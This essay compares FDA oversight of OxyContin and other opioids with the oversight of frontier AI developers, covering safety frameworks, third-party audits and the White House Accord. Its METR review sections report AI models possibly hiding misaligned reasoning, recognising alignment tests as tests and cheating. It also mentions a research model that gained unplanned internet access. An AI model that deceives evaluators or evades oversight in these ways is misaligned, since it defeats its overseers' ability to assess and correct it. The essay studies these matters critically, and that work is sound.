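| December 2013 | 39% of surveyed prescribers used the products for long-term pain outside cancer | August 2014: asks manufacturers to track prescribing to patients without tolerance, and to ask doctors why they prescribe outside cancer |
| December 2014 | 37% did so; manufacturers had not added the question | August 2015: repeats the request and asks for insurance data on tolerance |
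| December 2015 | 34% did so; 51% of patients lacked tolerance | November 2016: asks for a more detailed analysis and a meeting |
| December 2016 | 35% to 55% of patients lacked tolerance, depending on the product | December 2017: concludes that the programme is not meeting its overall goal, and asks manufacturers to validate their method |

FDA therefore had evidence of widespread off-label prescribing four years before it concluded that the programme was failing. It took seven to eleven months to respond to each of these reports, mostly by asking for more data. It never asked for insurance data on how many patients did not have cancer.

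FDA had loosened the rules early on. Doctors originally had to sign the statement "My patient is opioid tolerant". After manufacturers and some doctors complained that the requirements restricted clinical judgement, FDA replaced that statement with one that the doctor understood what tolerance meant. A doctor could truthfully sign the new version for a patient who had never taken an opioid.

Under the programme, the manufacturers could warn, suspend or remove a doctor who prescribed the products to patients without tolerance. In five years they reported no such prescribing and no removals, even though their own insurance analysis had found that 12,916 of 25,322 patients lacked tolerance. They had looked for violations mainly through programme reports, calls to a helpline and similar sources. Both this zero and the zero cases of withdrawal syndrome in Purdue's osteoarthritis trial resulted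 from the way cases were counted.

FDA had some reason for caution, because insurance records can miss earlier prescriptions and stricter rules might have kept the drugs from cancer patients who needed them. But even by the lowest estimate, more than a third of patients on one product were at risk of a fatal reaction. FDA could have restored the original statement while it checked the data.

In March 2019, a month after Rollman and colleagues published their findings, FDA announced that doctors would have to provide more documentation and that a registry would track serious harm to patients, according to Psychiatric News' *Study Finds REMS Program for Fentanyl Formulation Inadequate*. One commentator quoted there doubted that this would help much, because FDA has no authority to stop doctors from prescribing off-label. Federal inspectors who reviewed both opioid programmes put the words "Uncertain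 Effectiveness" in the title of their report, HHS OIG's *FDA's Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies*.

### Twelve years to measure the risks of long-term use

In September 2013 FDA ordered the manufacturers of extended-release opioids to study the effects of long-term use. It required four observational studies of misuse, addiction, overdose and death. It also required a clinical trial lasting at least a year to find out whether opioids can make patients more sensitive to pain, an effect called hyperalgesia.

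The manufacturers first had to work out how to measure addiction in people who take opioids for pain. After a public meeting in 2014, FDA decided that this needed several studies, and in February 2016 it replaced the original five requirements with eleven. Eight covered preparatory work, such as testing questionnaires. Four of those eight produced methods too inaccurate to use in the main studies.

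FDA expected results by March 2020. In 2017 the manufacturers told the agency that one of the two main studies would not finish recruiting until 2028, because fewer patients were starting these drugs and many who did were terminally ill. FDA allowed an extra year and broader entry criteria, but the pandemic then caused further delay. The manufacturers finished the overdose study in June 2021 and submitted the final reports on addiction in January 2023. FDA's advisers discussed both in May 2025.

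The delay had legitimate causes, and nothing in FDA's account suggests that the manufacturers stalled on purpose. But it left doctors without the results when they most needed them. Opioid prescriptions dispensed by American pharmacies fell from 263 million in 2012, the year before the order, to 127 million in 2023.

The addiction study followed two groups of patients who had recently started long-term opioid treatment. Over 12 months, about 22% began to misuse their opioids, for example by taking more than prescribed for pain, and about 9% began to take them for a high or another effect unrelated to treatment. The rate of new addiction depended on the definition. In the group on extended-release opioids, it was 5.8% under the standard psychiatric criteria and 1.4% when the researchers ignored symptoms in patients who were using the drug for pain. A manufacturer could accurately quote either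 number, so readers need to know which definition it chose.

The overdose study used insurance and death records. Within five years, about 1.5% of patients with commercial insurance or in a managed-care plan overdosed, compared with 4% of those on Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes. About 17% of first overdoses were fatal. If that share was similar in every group, roughly three to seven of every 1,000 patients died from a first overdose within five years.

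These estimates are uncertain. The overdose study lost track of about 80% of its patients and excluded those with a recent overdose, who may have been at the highest risk. Neither study included similar patients who were not taking opioids long-term, so the studies can't show how much of the harm the drugs caused. Even so, the lower figure for addiction is about one patient in 70 within a year, while Purdue's sales material had cited a letter reporting about one case in 3,000 hospital patients.

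### The 2025 label changes and the missing trial

In July 2025, the FDA told manufacturers to add the results of both studies to opioid labels and to warn more clearly that higher doses carry more risk and that the danger continues throughout treatment (FDA, 2025). It also ordered them to remove the phrase "extended treatment period" from the indication, because it might mislead readers into thinking there was evidence that opioids are safe and effective indefinitely. Purdue had seen similar wording in the 2001 label as a commercial opportunity.

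FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, called the change "long-overdue". In the same announcement, FDA acknowledged that it had first approved OxyContin without data to support long-term use in many of the patient groups that later received it. OxyContin is still on sale, now from Knoa Pharma (2026), under a label that took effect on May 1, 2026.

The new studies measured harm, but they did not test whether opioids still relieve pain after a year. FDA has asked for the clinical trial to measure long-term effectiveness as well as hyperalgesia. The manufacturers ended their first attempt in 2018 because they could not recruit enough patients, according to Pink Sheet's *Opioid Long-Term Effectiveness*. FDA's advisers considered a new design in April 2023. In July 2025 the agency still said that a trial "will address" the question, and it is unclear how far the trial has progressed in 2026. Doctors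 now have estimates of the risks of long-term treatment, but they still lack a trial result on the benefit to weigh against them.

### Promises in AI safety frameworks

AI developers also make promises, mostly in their safety frameworks, about what they will do once a model is in use or becomes more capable. A framework resembles a REMS that the manufacturer wrote and approved itself, and the developer can usually change it without anyone else's permission.

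Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of the frameworks from xAI and Google DeepMind. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards. By August, it said only that it "may" give outside testers or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications. It had also said it would notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain emergencies, but the later version said only that it "may" do so.

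Google DeepMind made several promises less specific. The older version of its threshold for models that speed up AI research gave doubling the pace of 2020 to 2024 as an example, while the newer version refers only to "historical rates". If a model made research 2.1 times as fast, an outsider could have shown that it passed the older example, but could only argue about whether it meets the newer wording. The company also previously said it would update its safety cases through further testing, and now says it may update them if it considers this necessary.

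Companies' commitments to look for previously unknown risks are especially weak. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on them, and only Meta promised to keep looking after release. OpenAI once planned a team effort to find new kinds of risk but dropped it from its later framework.

Outside reviews can have the same weakness as the training programme for opioid prescribers. Anthropic promised a third-party review about once a year, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had written the required reports on time without checking whether its safeguards had prevented misuse.

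### Why developers revise their commitments

Developers have reasonable grounds for changing a framework. They wrote the early versions before they knew how capable models would become or which tests would work, and a rule that made sense then may now waste effort or miss the real danger. FDA also changed the design of the addiction study when the original entry criteria proved impractical. Some companies may have shortened their public documents while keeping or strengthening their internal rules, which outsiders can't see.

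Competition is another reason, because a company that pauses while its rivals continue may lose customers and influence without making the world much safer. Version 3 of Anthropic's framework dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally. Anthropic published a long explanation, whereas xAI and Google DeepMind made their changes without a clear justification. Defenders of flexibility also argue that rigid commitments can distort how a company assesses risk, since it may be tempted to interpret test results so that they don't trigger a burdensome rule.

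The argument from competition could let safety standards slip gradually. Google DeepMind's newer framework lets it consider how much risk a model adds compared with rivals' models. Suppose one company's filter misses 2% of dangerous requests. A rival could defend missing 3% as a small increase, and another company could then defend 4%. Each step would look minor, but together they would double the failure rate. A fixed limit would prevent this, but it would sometimes hold back a company whose rivals ignore it.

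Publishing the reasons for a revision helps outsiders judge it, but doesn't restore the lost commitment. Critics can use Anthropic's explanation to argue with its decision, but they can no longer hold the company to a promise to pause.

### OpenAI's November 2026 rules

OpenAI, by contrast, added safety rules after an incident. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, because a research model had gained limited internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published in November, describes the new rules. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, prepares safety cases, and requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff and again before release.

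Tying the review to these steps is better than setting a calendar date. FDA's required studies ran years late while the drugs stayed on sale, but a model that must wait for its review can't go into use until the review is done. The review before staff use also matters because a model can do damage inside a company long before customers see it, as the September incident suggests.

The rule's strength depends on what would make a model fail the review, and requiring a review doesn't set that standard. Under the OpenAI framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed, the company's leaders made the final decisions, including whether to accept any remaining risk, though a board committee could reverse them. If the leaders still have that authority, they could read a weak safety case and release the model anyway.

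OpenAI also reports that a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Someone with access could test this figure, but it excludes the time before a person or a monitor gives the order. If staff took six hours to notice a problem, the model could cause harm throughout those six hours. OpenAI could make the figure much more informative by also reporting how quickly it detects problems in drills.

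### Dates, measures, checks and consequences

A promise is easier to enforce if it has a deadline, a measure of success, an outside check and a consequence for failure. The opioid programmes show that all four matter. The training programme had a deadline, a target and a yearly FDA review, but it continued even though the manufacturers missed the target by more than half.

| Promise | Date | Measure | Outside check | Consequence |
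|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opioid manufacturers: train prescribers | 2016 | 60% of prescribers | FDA review | No penalty reported |
| Opioid manufacturers: study long-term risks | March 2020, later extended | Rates of addiction and overdose | FDA review and public meeting | New label warnings, in 2025 |
| xAI, August 2025: share unredacted publications with outside testers | None in the wording | None in the wording | Optional | Hard to enforce, because "may" permits refusal |
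| Google DeepMind, newer framework: update safety cases | When the company considers it necessary | None in the wording | No firm commitment | Hard to enforce, for the same reason |
| Anthropic, before version 3: third-party review | About once a year | Whether it followed procedures | Yes | Possible California fine for breaking its framework |
| OpenAI, November 2026: review models | Before staff use and before release | A safety case, which needs a pass mark | Needs access to internal records | A model waits until its review |
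| New York law: report serious incidents | Within 72 hours, from 2027 | Whether the developer reported | State office | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |

California can fine a company that breaks its own framework, but the company could reduce its risk of a fine by loosening the wording before a difficult release. Regulators would need to compare each new version with the last and ask the company to explain every change from "will" to "may".

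New York's duty to report incidents is the only AI promise in the table that directly concerns harm or near-harm, and the developer can't rewrite it. But it still relies on the developer to notice incidents. The fentanyl manufacturers reported no improper prescribing because their usual sources had not detected it, and Anthropic's first search of its test records missed evidence of unauthorised access to real systems. A regulator that receives no incident reports should therefore ask how the developer looked for incidents and how many it would have expected to find.

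## Who the reviewers are and what they depend on

A reviewer usually has to rely on the company to explain how it looked for harm. The company holds the data and employs many of the people who understand the product. It may also pay for the review, control what the reviewer can see, or be a likely future employer. Under these conditions, an honest reviewer can gradually come to share the company's view.

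Suppose a reviewer asks about an odd result, and a company scientist who has worked on the product for years offers a plausible explanation. The reviewer has no other data to check it against and accepts it. After thirty such conversations, most of what the reviewer knows about the product comes from the company, even though nobody has lied or paid a bribe. The people whom the product might harm rarely have as much contact with the reviewer.

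### Purdue's help and the reviewers' later jobs

Purdue admitted to prosecutors in 2007 that FDA had completed its 1995 medical reviews of OxyContin "with Purdue's assistance". It is unclear from that phrase what the company did. Manufacturers routinely answer reviewers' questions, and the law requires them to produce the evidence, so some help is normal. The safety reviewer also refused to allow a claim that the drug was better than others, which would be surprising if Purdue had controlled the outcome.

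The FDA's two principal reviewers of the application both later took jobs at Purdue, according to Kolodny. This is stronger evidence of a close relationship, but it doesn't prove that either treated the application leniently in 1995. They may have gone to Purdue because few employers outside the industry need people who can assess an opioid application. Still, the prospect of such a job gives reviewers a reason to stay on good terms with a manufacturer, and nobody else can tell at the time whether it is affecting their work.

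Kolodny also cites a 2018 study in which 11 of 16 FDA medical reviewers involved in approving 28 products had gone to work for companies they had regulated. A former head of the FDA's painkiller division set up a consultancy that offered to help drug makers bring products to market. These examples show that such moves happened well beyond Purdue, but they don't show how the moves affected approvals. To measure that, researchers would have to compare decisions on similar applications by reviewers who later joined industry and by those who stayed.

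### The 2002 panel and the $35,000 meetings

In January 2002, the FDA asked ten outside experts whether to narrow the approved uses on opioid labels so that companies could no longer market the drugs for common kinds of chronic pain. Eight of the ten had financial ties to pharmaceutical companies, including Purdue. The panel advised against the change, and Kolodny argues that the FDA lost an early opportunity to curb overprescribing.

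The large number of experts with ties doesn't show that the ties decided the advice. Not every tie was to Purdue, and many pain specialists at the time sincerely believed that doctors were undertreating pain. Ten experts without ties might have given the same answer. FDA couldn't find out, because only two of its experts had no ties, and they could not have outvoted the rest. The agency was also free to reject the advice.

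Kolodny's other example concerns enriched trials. He writes that FDA decided to accept this design for painkillers after discussing it with drug company executives at private meetings hosted by an organisation called IMMPACT. The companies paid up to $35,000 each to attend.

The payments show that companies could buy time with officials who were deciding how to test the companies' own drugs. They don't prove that FDA accepted a bad method for money, because FDA has good reason to discuss trial methods with the companies that run trials, and the enriched design has serious defenders who didn't need a private meeting to make their case. FDA could have heard the same arguments at a public meeting, where critics could have raised the problem of withdrawal in patients switched to placebo.

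### Outside objections to Zohydro ER and Dsuvia

FDA's advisers were stricter than the agency on Zohydro ER, an extended-release form of the opioid hydrocodone. Existing hydrocodone products also contained acetaminophen, which can damage the liver if people take too much. Zohydro ER avoided that danger, but its first version had no abuse-deterrent features. Brillient recounts that in December 2012 the advisers agreed the drug met FDA's standards for safety and effectiveness, but voted 11 to 2, with one abstention, against approving it because they feared people would abuse it.

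The FDA approved the drug the following October, concluding that for patients whose doctors prescribed it carefully, the balance of benefit and risk "falls firmly on the side of approval". Attorneys general from 28 states and Guam asked the agency to reconsider or to set a timetable for an abuse-deterrent version. Members of Congress introduced bills to force the drug off the market. Massachusetts tried to stop doctors from prescribing it until the state had adequate safeguards, but a federal court blocked the order because federal law took precedence.

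FDA and its advisers disagreed mainly about whose harm should count. The agency focused on patients who took the drug as prescribed, while the advisers also considered people who might get it in other ways. Nothing in Brillient's account suggests that the manufacturer improperly influenced the decision. FDA has also refused to approve opioids. It turned down Hydexor, a painkiller combined with an anti-nausea drug, three times and rejected the manufacturer's appeal in 2019.

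Dsuvia raised a different problem, because critics objected to how FDA had consulted its advisers. Dsuvia is a tablet of sufentanil, a powerful opioid, and dissolves under the tongue. The manufacturer developed it with the Department of Defense, which wanted a painkiller for battlefields where an intravenous drip might be impractical. In October 2018 FDA's committee on painkillers voted 10 to 3 for approval. FDA often also consults its drug safety committee about opioids, but this time it did not include the full committee. Public Citizen argued in a letter that this made a favourable vote more likely. The chair of the painkiller committee, who had missed the meeting because of a scheduling conflict, signed the letter.

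The absent experts might not have changed the result, because to reverse the 10 to 3 vote they would have had to cast at least eight more votes against the drug than for it. But FDA also chose the questions, and it did not ask the committee whether Dsuvia had advantages over existing opioids. Some members found the risk to the public hard to judge because the only evidence came from a study in hospitals.

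The FDA approved Dsuvia in November 2018 for use only in certified medical settings. Its commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, stressed these restrictions and the military's need for the drug. He also said the FDA should consider whether to require new opioids to be "sufficiently better than existing drugs" before approving them. Two members of Congress welcomed the idea but asked why the agency had not considered it before approving Dsuvia.

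### FDA's defence and its critics' interests

FDA's top drug official told Senator Maggie Hassan in a January 2020 letter that the agency had properly enforced the law. The law partly supports this defence. FDA generally can't require a new drug to be better than existing ones, and it has to consider patients in severe pain as well as people who might misuse the drug. Brillient's experts found that between 2017 and early 2023 FDA had made "clear, important progress" in considering wider public health effects. They also advised the agency to ask Congress for more power over opioid approvals and advertising.

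FDA commissioned that review, so the review has its own possible conflict of interest. The experts were academics at Ohio State University who worked from public documents, which limited what they could discover. FDA corrected facts in parts of the report but had no input on the experts' assessments or recommendations.

Some of FDA's leading critics have interests opposed to the industry's. Kolodny and a coauthor of the study of 48 opioid applications have both worked for plaintiffs suing opioid companies. Such work can be well paid and gives critics a reason to stress the industry's influence. Anyone can still check the votes and the job moves. Readers have more reason for caution when a critic explains *why* officials acted as they did, as Kolodny does when he attributes FDA's acceptance of enriched trials to its close ties with industry.

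### Who pays for AI reviews and who controls them

External review of AI models is much newer, and its terms vary widely. In their January paper on auditing, Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user. Developers typically arranged deeper access through confidential contracts and could substantially influence when the work happened, what it covered and what the evaluator published. Some system cards did not even name the evaluators.

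Government institutes in Britain and the United States also test models before release. They are publicly funded, so they don't need developers' money, but they still need developers' cooperation. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) describes an American arrangement that lets companies submit models for government testing up to 30 days before release, with confidentiality requirements. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can hire enough specialists to do all the auditing, but they want governments to set standards for private auditors and punish negligent ones.

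METR, a nonprofit, has said it does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, although some developers have given it free model access and computing credits. The auditors that companies have promised to hire under the White House Accord will have a more direct financial tie to those companies.

| Kind of review | Who pays | Who sets the scope | What reviewers see | Who can publish | How long it lasts |
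|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | Taxpayers | Institute and developer, by agreement | Models before release, and sometimes their reasoning and internal documents | Depends on the agreement | Up to 30 days before release in the American scheme |
| Contracted evaluators | Sometimes the developer | The contract, with much influence from the developer | Usually what an ordinary user sees | Often depends on the developer | Usually a single round of tests |
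| METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | METR says it takes no payment from developers | The claims in Anthropic's report, plus METR's questions | From the report alone to unredacted drafts and staff interviews | METR, though Anthropic could veto its review of the August 2026 report | About one to three months for two reviews in early 2026 |
| Auditors under the White House Accord | The company that hires them | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | No date for finishing |

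### What METR saw in its first review

METR has repeatedly reviewed Anthropic's arguments that its models pose little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. The first was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR read the unredacted report, a critique by an internal Anthropic team and samples of test data, and interviewed key employees. It also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the work behind it.

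This access let METR compare the full text with the public version, from which Anthropic had removed some passages. METR found that Anthropic had marked every redaction accurately and had reasonable grounds for the redactions, such as protecting trade secrets. Readers still had to trust METR's judgement about the missing text, but they no longer had to rely on Anthropic's alone.

METR agreed that the risk was very low. It mainly disagreed with the claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought the model might reason towards a harmful action without writing the reasoning down, and Anthropic's tests could then miss it. It considered this unlikely, and thought a model with such limited abilities would pose little risk of sabotage anyway.

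An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, but the published version listed 9 and 3. The drop could mean the review worked, since Anthropic fixed many of the problems in its report before publication. But Anthropic also answered some objections privately, and outsiders couldn't judge whether METR was right to accept those answers. A reviewer who was slowly adopting the company's view would also drop objections after private conversations.

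METR dealt with part of this problem in 2026 by publishing separate reviews of Anthropic's original and revised reports. It recommends that readers use its review of the original, which records the objections METR had before Anthropic made changes.

### Agreement with the conclusion but not the evidence

METR's reviewers agreed in *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". However, they found significant weaknesses in the reasoning behind three of Anthropic's four general claims. They were uncertain about one of these claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests.

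METR had two major objections. The first was that the model might have recognised the alignment tests as tests, and Anthropic had not analysed in depth how this affected the model's behaviour. METR also knew of clearly misaligned actions, such as cheating, and some minor ones that Anthropic's assessment had missed. The second objection was that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. Anthropic relied mainly on a small survey of its own employees, which METR did not expect to detect dangerous new abilities reliably.

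In private correspondence, Anthropic told METR that a test of the model's ability to carry out suspicious tasks unnoticed had methodological problems and had probably overstated that ability. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments. An outsider who saw only the published score could not have drawn either conclusion.

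In May, METR (2026) was more critical of another Anthropic argument, that Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. It wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic had again used a staff survey, and had counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters when so few people are surveyed. For example, if nine of ten employees say a model can't do their job and the tenth doesn't reply, reporting ten negative answers hides the possibility that the tenth would have said yes.

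METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low based only on the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. A company could therefore truthfully say that METR agreed with its conclusion, and a customer would wrongly assume METR had found the company's evidence sufficient.

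The sabotage review also relied partly on Opus 4.6 having been in public use for weeks without a major incident. METR wrote that it would have been less confident otherwise. That evidence did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model, so it could not have justified the decision. A few weeks without a major incident are also weaker evidence against sabotage that a model tries to hide than against obvious failures.

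METR's published criticisms are good evidence that it does not simply repeat Anthropic's view. But it still needs Anthropic's permission to see internal material, and a developer could respond to an unwelcome review by offering less access next time. In its later project with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR tested internal models and wrote a private report for each company. The companies had a say in how their non-public evidence was used.

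Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can also request an external review of a risk report. When Mowshowitz wrote about the August 2026 report, the trust had not requested a review of it, and he urged the trust to request one next time. Such a request would at least take the decision to seek a review away from the managers whose work the reviewers would examine.

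### Four levels of assurance

Readers need to know how deeply a reviewer looked to judge what the reviewer's approval is worth. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to make this clear. At level 1, auditors typically spend a few weeks to a few months on one AI system. They test several versions, switch some safeguards on and off, and see limited internal information, but they rely heavily on what the company tells them.

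Level 2 takes months and covers the company's practices as well as its models. Auditors interview staff in several departments, read unredacted safety cases and records of decisions, and repeat a sample of the company's tests. They also check whether the model they tested is the one the public uses.

At level 3, a lead auditor works with the company for several years, has full access to its models and can examine any area of concern. Level 4 adds continuous checks to catch a company that is trying to deceive the auditors. Neither is feasible yet. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a starting point for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They warn that audits at levels 1 and 2 may find honest mistakes but are less likely to uncover deliberate deception.

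An audit can also reach correct conclusions about one product that don't hold for the whole company. For example, auditors might correctly find that a public chatbot is well protected, but the company's staff might be using a more capable model with fewer safeguards. Or the company might loosen a filter a week after the audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and to withdraw the findings when those conditions change.

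One proposal for protecting auditors' independence is to have them disclose financial ties, work under standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient firm, and observe a waiting period when they move to or from a developer. The proposal cites Enron and Wirecard as warnings of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. This is a particular danger in frontier AI, which has few large developers. A waiting period would reduce the temptation FDA reviewers faced, but it would also make it harder to hire from the few people who understand these models.

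The paper's authors have interests too, since they include staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that could get more work or influence if auditing spread. The paper counts METR's review of Anthropic's first sabotage report among the earliest level 1 audits. Its lead author works for AVERI, a group that promotes such auditing. The proposed levels are still useful, because anyone can compare an audit's length and access with the published descriptions.

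### Auditors under the White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the work (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The Accord created no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

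The companies later agreed on dates for each to hire an external auditor (December 31, 2026) and to have minimum standards for its internal controls in place (January 31, 2027). Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, the Accord also leaves open who may act as an auditor, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could therefore hire an auditor that had helped design its controls. The gap is real, although Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules on who may do them.

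The order of the deadlines adds a difficulty, because a company may hire its auditor a month before it has to finish its own standards for its controls. If the auditor helps write those standards, it will later have to judge its own work, but if it doesn't, it may have to agree on a scope and a price before it knows what it will be checking. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring a firm to spend two weeks on one model, or by opening its records to a team of specialists for a year.

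## How far the comparison between opioids and AI holds

AI developers make a different kind of product under different rules, so Purdue's guilty plea is no evidence about them. The opioid record is a useful warning for AI only if the launch and marketing of OxyContin did serious harm and the conditions that let misleading claims pass review also exist in AI.

### Five states with triplicate prescription forms

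OxyContin went on sale across the United States in January 1996, so there were no states without it to use as a comparison. Alpert, Evans and colleagues found states where the drug sold much less at first, in *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (2021). The team includes researchers from both studies that linked the 2010 tablet to heroin deaths.

In 1996 California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas required doctors to use a triplicate form when they prescribed the most tightly controlled drugs. The doctor kept one copy and gave the patient two for the pharmacy, which sent one to a state monitoring agency. Doctors disliked the paperwork and the thought of officials questioning their decisions. Purdue learned this from its focus groups in 1995, and the resulting report recommended that "the product should only be positioned to physicians in non-triplicate states".

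By 2000, the other states were receiving more than twice as much OxyContin per person as the triplicate states. Alpert and colleagues compared how overdose deaths had changed in the two groups since the early 1990s. Before 1996, the trends were similar, and the triplicate states had the higher death rate. Within a few years, the other states had the higher rate.

From 1996 to 2000, the other states averaged about 5.5 overdose deaths per 100,000 people a year. If their rate had changed as it did in the triplicate states, it would have been about 4.2, so the actual rate was 31% higher. The excess grew to 68% in 2001–2010 and 76% in 2011–2017. If the other states had started out as triplicate states, they would have had 34% fewer overdose deaths and 45% fewer opioid overdose deaths over the whole period.

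Several checks make a coincidence unlikely. Hydrocodone, a similar painkiller that mostly did not require the triplicate form, reached both groups of states in nearly identical amounts. Suicides and deaths from alcoholic liver disease did not follow the same pattern as overdoses. No other combination of five states had such low growth in overdose deaths in all three periods.

The evidence points to marketing as the cause of the gap in overdose deaths, rather than to the forms making doctors cautious about opioids in general. Alpert and colleagues tested this by looking at Indiana and Michigan, which had dropped their triplicate forms in 1994. Overdose deaths there rose much as they did in states that had never used the forms. Purdue had a reason to avoid only the states that still had the forms at launch. It also concentrated its sales visits on doctors who already prescribed the most, which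 would explain why the gap lasted after the last triplicate programme ended in 2004.

The evidence on marketing is less direct than the evidence on deaths. The researchers had no figures for what Purdue spent in each state at launch. They inferred the difference in marketing from company documents and from payments to doctors in 2013–2016, which were 44% to 71% higher per person outside the triplicate states. The evidence from Indiana and Michigan is also limited, because they are only two states and had used the forms for less than a decade.

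The drug had the same FDA approval and label in all fifty states, so the study can't show what would have happened if FDA had rejected the drug or removed the sentence on abuse liability. It also can't separate the effect of false claims from that of ordinary salesmanship. But it does show that the harm from one approved drug varied greatly with how widely doctors prescribed it.

The researchers also estimated that OxyContin's introduction explains 79% of the rise in the national overdose death rate since 1996. This estimate is less certain than the comparison between states, because OxyContin was sold in every state and the researchers had to extrapolate from less OxyContin to none. It also includes later deaths from heroin and fentanyl, and leaves out any benefit to patients whose pain the drug relieved.

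### Poverty, medical culture and illegal supply

In *Opioid Crisis*, Dasgupta, Beletsky and Ciccarone (2018) argue that economic and social upheaval fundamentally drives the crisis, and that people use opioids as a refuge from trauma, isolation and hopelessness. They accept that prescribing increased the supply, but ask why so many people wanted the drugs. They point out that opioid prescriptions fell by 13% between 2012 and 2015 while the overdose death rate rose by 38%. Counties with the weakest social ties also tend to have the most overdoses.

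Poverty does not explain the timing of the opioid epidemic well. Currie and Schwandt (2023), in *The Opioid Epidemic Was Not Caused by Economic Distress*, note that the epidemic took hold in the prosperous years before 2008 and that the recession that followed had a negligible effect on opioid deaths. They cite research that attributes at most one-ninth of the growth in drug deaths to long-term economic decline. Yet people without a bachelor's degree were more than twice as likely to die of an overdose as those with one. Disadvantage seems to have affected who died more than when deaths began to rise.

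Cutler and Glaeser (2021), in *When Innovation Goes Wrong*, combine the two accounts. They argue that the main change was in supply, as new and supposedly safer painkillers came onto the market, and that more of these drugs went to places where physical pain and poor mental health were more common. If they are right, a misleading safety claim would do the most harm where people were already vulnerable.

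Medical culture was also changing. *A Critical Review of the Social and Behavioral Contributions* describes a campaign by pain societies and the Joint Commission, which accredits American health care organisations, to change how doctors treated long-term pain. This national shift alone can't explain why five states did so much better than the rest. But it may have made Purdue's message easier to believe, and the company's sales campaign might have failed twenty years earlier.

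According to *Changing dynamics of the drug overdose epidemic in the United States*, overdose deaths from all drugs have followed an exponential curve since at least 1979, long before OxyContin, so the opioid epidemic may be part of an older process. But a smooth national curve can hide large differences between states and drugs, and it doesn't show that deaths would have kept rising as fast without OxyContin.

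Illegal supply matters most for the later years. Nadeau and colleagues report that illicit opioids accounted for 73% of opioid deaths in 2019, after years in which prescription opioids had killed more people. *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* reports that deaths from fentanyl and similar drugs peaked at 76,000 in 2023. The annual rate then fell by more than a third by the end of 2024, possibly because of a disruption in the illegal trade. Changes this large can happen for reasons unrelated to what Purdue told doctors in the 1990s.

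Fentanyl and heroin deaths have also been concentrated in the Northeast, where New York was the only triplicate state, so part of the later gap between the two groups could come from where fentanyl arrived first. Alpert and colleagues got similar results when they allowed for regional trends, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it. Their estimates up to 2010 are more secure, because in those years the groups differed mainly in deaths from prescription opioids. OxyContin's launch and marketing were probably a leading cause of that first wave of deaths and one of several causes of the later ones.

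### Fixed tablets and changing models

A drug regulator can combine the experiences of thousands of patients because they all took the same product. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) explain in *An FDA for AI?* that this is much harder with an AI model. A customer can train it further or connect it to new tools, and either change may alter its risks. The developer can also adjust a filter without renaming the product. Purdue, by contrast, needed the FDA's approval before it changed its tablet in 2010. A safety claim about a model therefore goes out of date sooner than one about a drug, and it is of little use unless it specifies the version and settings tested.

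Drug reviewers also know more than AI reviewers about what might go wrong. Medicines often damage the liver, for example, so there are established ways to measure that risk. AI reviewers may have to look for harms that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this problem with the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

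The OxyContin review went wrong over addiction, a danger of opioids that everyone involved already knew about, so reviewers can learn little from it about harms that nobody has imagined. If anything, this makes the case more worrying for AI, where reviewers know less about the dangers and have no power to refuse a licence.

Waiting for evidence from ordinary use would also be riskier with AI. Even with opioids, such evidence came slowly. In 1997, OxyContin's second year, the gap that Alpert and colleagues later found was only 0.28 deaths per 100,000 people, or 28 deaths in a state of 10 million. Someone studying complete death records that year would have had little reason for alarm. No single year's gap was statistically significant until after 2001. By 2017, the gap was 11.32 deaths per 100,000, or about 1,130 deaths in a state of the same size.

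Opioid deaths accumulated gradually, so FDA could strengthen the label before most of the harm had occurred. If a model helped someone release a dangerous pathogen, the first clear evidence could be the catastrophe itself. Some AI harms also accumulate gradually, such as those from a chatbot that occasionally worsens a user's mental health. For these harms, records of ordinary use are valuable, and developers can collect them much faster than FDA collected data on addiction.

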